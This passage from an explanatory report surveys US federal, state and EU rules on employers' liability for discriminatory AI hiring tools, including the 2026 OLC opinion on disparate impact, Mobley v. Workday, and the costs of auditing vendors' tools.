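Deleting records would still be risky if the guidelines were rescinded. Ogletree Deakins points out that applicants could still sue, and employers would lose an accepted way to prove that a procedure is job-related. Courts might also continue to find the guidelines' principles persuasive. The firm recommends keeping validation records and conducting analyses through a lawyer, since a candid internal test could otherwise become evidence in a lawsuit.

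### Federal policy on disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026, concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race.

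The opinion would keep disparate-impact claims only to detect probable intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related. The applicant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain, so a screening tool's legality should still depend on whether it measures what the job requires. This argument seems strong for pymetrics, because presuming that its scores are job-related would mean assuming something that Bommasani and colleagues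 had no data to test.

The opinion hasn't changed the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Private plaintiffs can still sue, though Crowell & Moring expects defendants to adopt the opinion's arguments. An employer can't know which view a court will take, so it should use one cut-off for everyone and have evidence that the tool predicts performance. The employer's own records matter under either view, because a vendor's pooled ratio can't show whether the tool caused a disparity at that employer.

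### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday after employers using its platform rejected more than 100 of his applications. Workday argued that it only supplied software. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because its tools allegedly took part in deciding whom to reject. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward provisionally as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

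Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, but they mean that a vendor can be at legal risk along with its customers. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb says that courts are letting claims against vendors proceed but that employers are still responsible for the outcome.

The collective claim concerns age, which most vendor reports leave out. New York City's audits don't have to cover age, and the Uniform Guidelines don't apply to it. The Office of Legal Counsel also declined to address age claims, so its opinion gives Workday little help against this claim. An employer should ask for results by age even if no rule requires the vendor to publish them.

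### State and European rules

California regulators say existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). State regulations in force since October 1, 2025 make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case. The quality, recency and scope of the testing also count, so an old report on other employers' applicants is likely to help an employer less than a recent test on its own applicants. Employers must keep the related records for four years.

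An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Cunningham and Witt explain that an employer violates the act if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating, or if it fails to give notice that it uses AI in employment decisions. The act also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. It generally covers anyone with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year. The state has postponed the detailed rules on notice, but not the act itself.

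Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. Lawmakers delayed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, to allow time for revisions, so an employer should check the current text and start date before making plans.

Connecticut requires disclosure rather than audits, although courts there may consider anti-bias testing. Cunningham and Witt say the state's framework for hiring tools starts on October 1, 2027, while Giella reports that the act took effect in October 2026, possibly because different parts start at different times.

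The EU AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk. An employer that controls the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose. This duty could cover the job description and past records the employer supplies, but probably not who chooses to apply. The employer must also monitor the tool in use. The vendor must use data that reflect the setting where the tool will operate, as far as the tool's purpose requires. This is close to requiring that the test applicants resemble the real ones. Neither data duty sets a minimum impact ratio.

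These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date now applies.

### Who should pay for the checking

A small employer could fairly object that it can't do most of this, because it has too few applicants to confirm a vendor's figure of 0.90, no statistician, and little power to negotiate a contract. If the law makes it responsible anyway, the employer may buy a reassuring report or go back to informal screening that nobody measures.

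Shared audits are a partial solution. The Uniform Guidelines encourage employers to run validity studies together. An employer that takes part doesn't need separate evidence unless its own situation is likely to affect validity significantly. Employers using the same tool could also share the cost of impact tests, as long as the results are kept separate for each employer and job.

Vendors are better placed to analyse results by job, estimate the spread and search for alternatives, because they already have the records. If this work costs $50,000, dividing it among 156 clients, the number pymetrics had, comes to about $320 each. Even if the vendor passes on the cost, this is far cheaper than 156 separate studies. But the vendor also gains from a favourable result, so an outside auditor should be able to check the records.

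Regulators could also supply data, but the United States is moving to collect less of it. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by job category, sex and race. The reports cost employers an estimated $273 million or so a year, according to Ogletree Deakins. Commissioner Kotagal objected that demographic data remain important for disparate-impact analyses and validation studies, according to a summary by the law firm Seyfarth.

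These reports were never enough to check a screening tool, though. They count employees, not applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from them, and they leave out most private employers with fewer than 100 staff. A regulator would help small employers more by collecting vendors' counts of who applied and who passed.

That would leave the small employer with work it can manage: keeping its own counts, telling the vendor which cut-off it uses, running a name-swap test if the tool reads résumés, and acting on a severe result. It is reasonable to hold an employer responsible for those tasks, but much less reasonable to expect one with 400 applicants to measure how the results of a vendor's tool vary across an industry.
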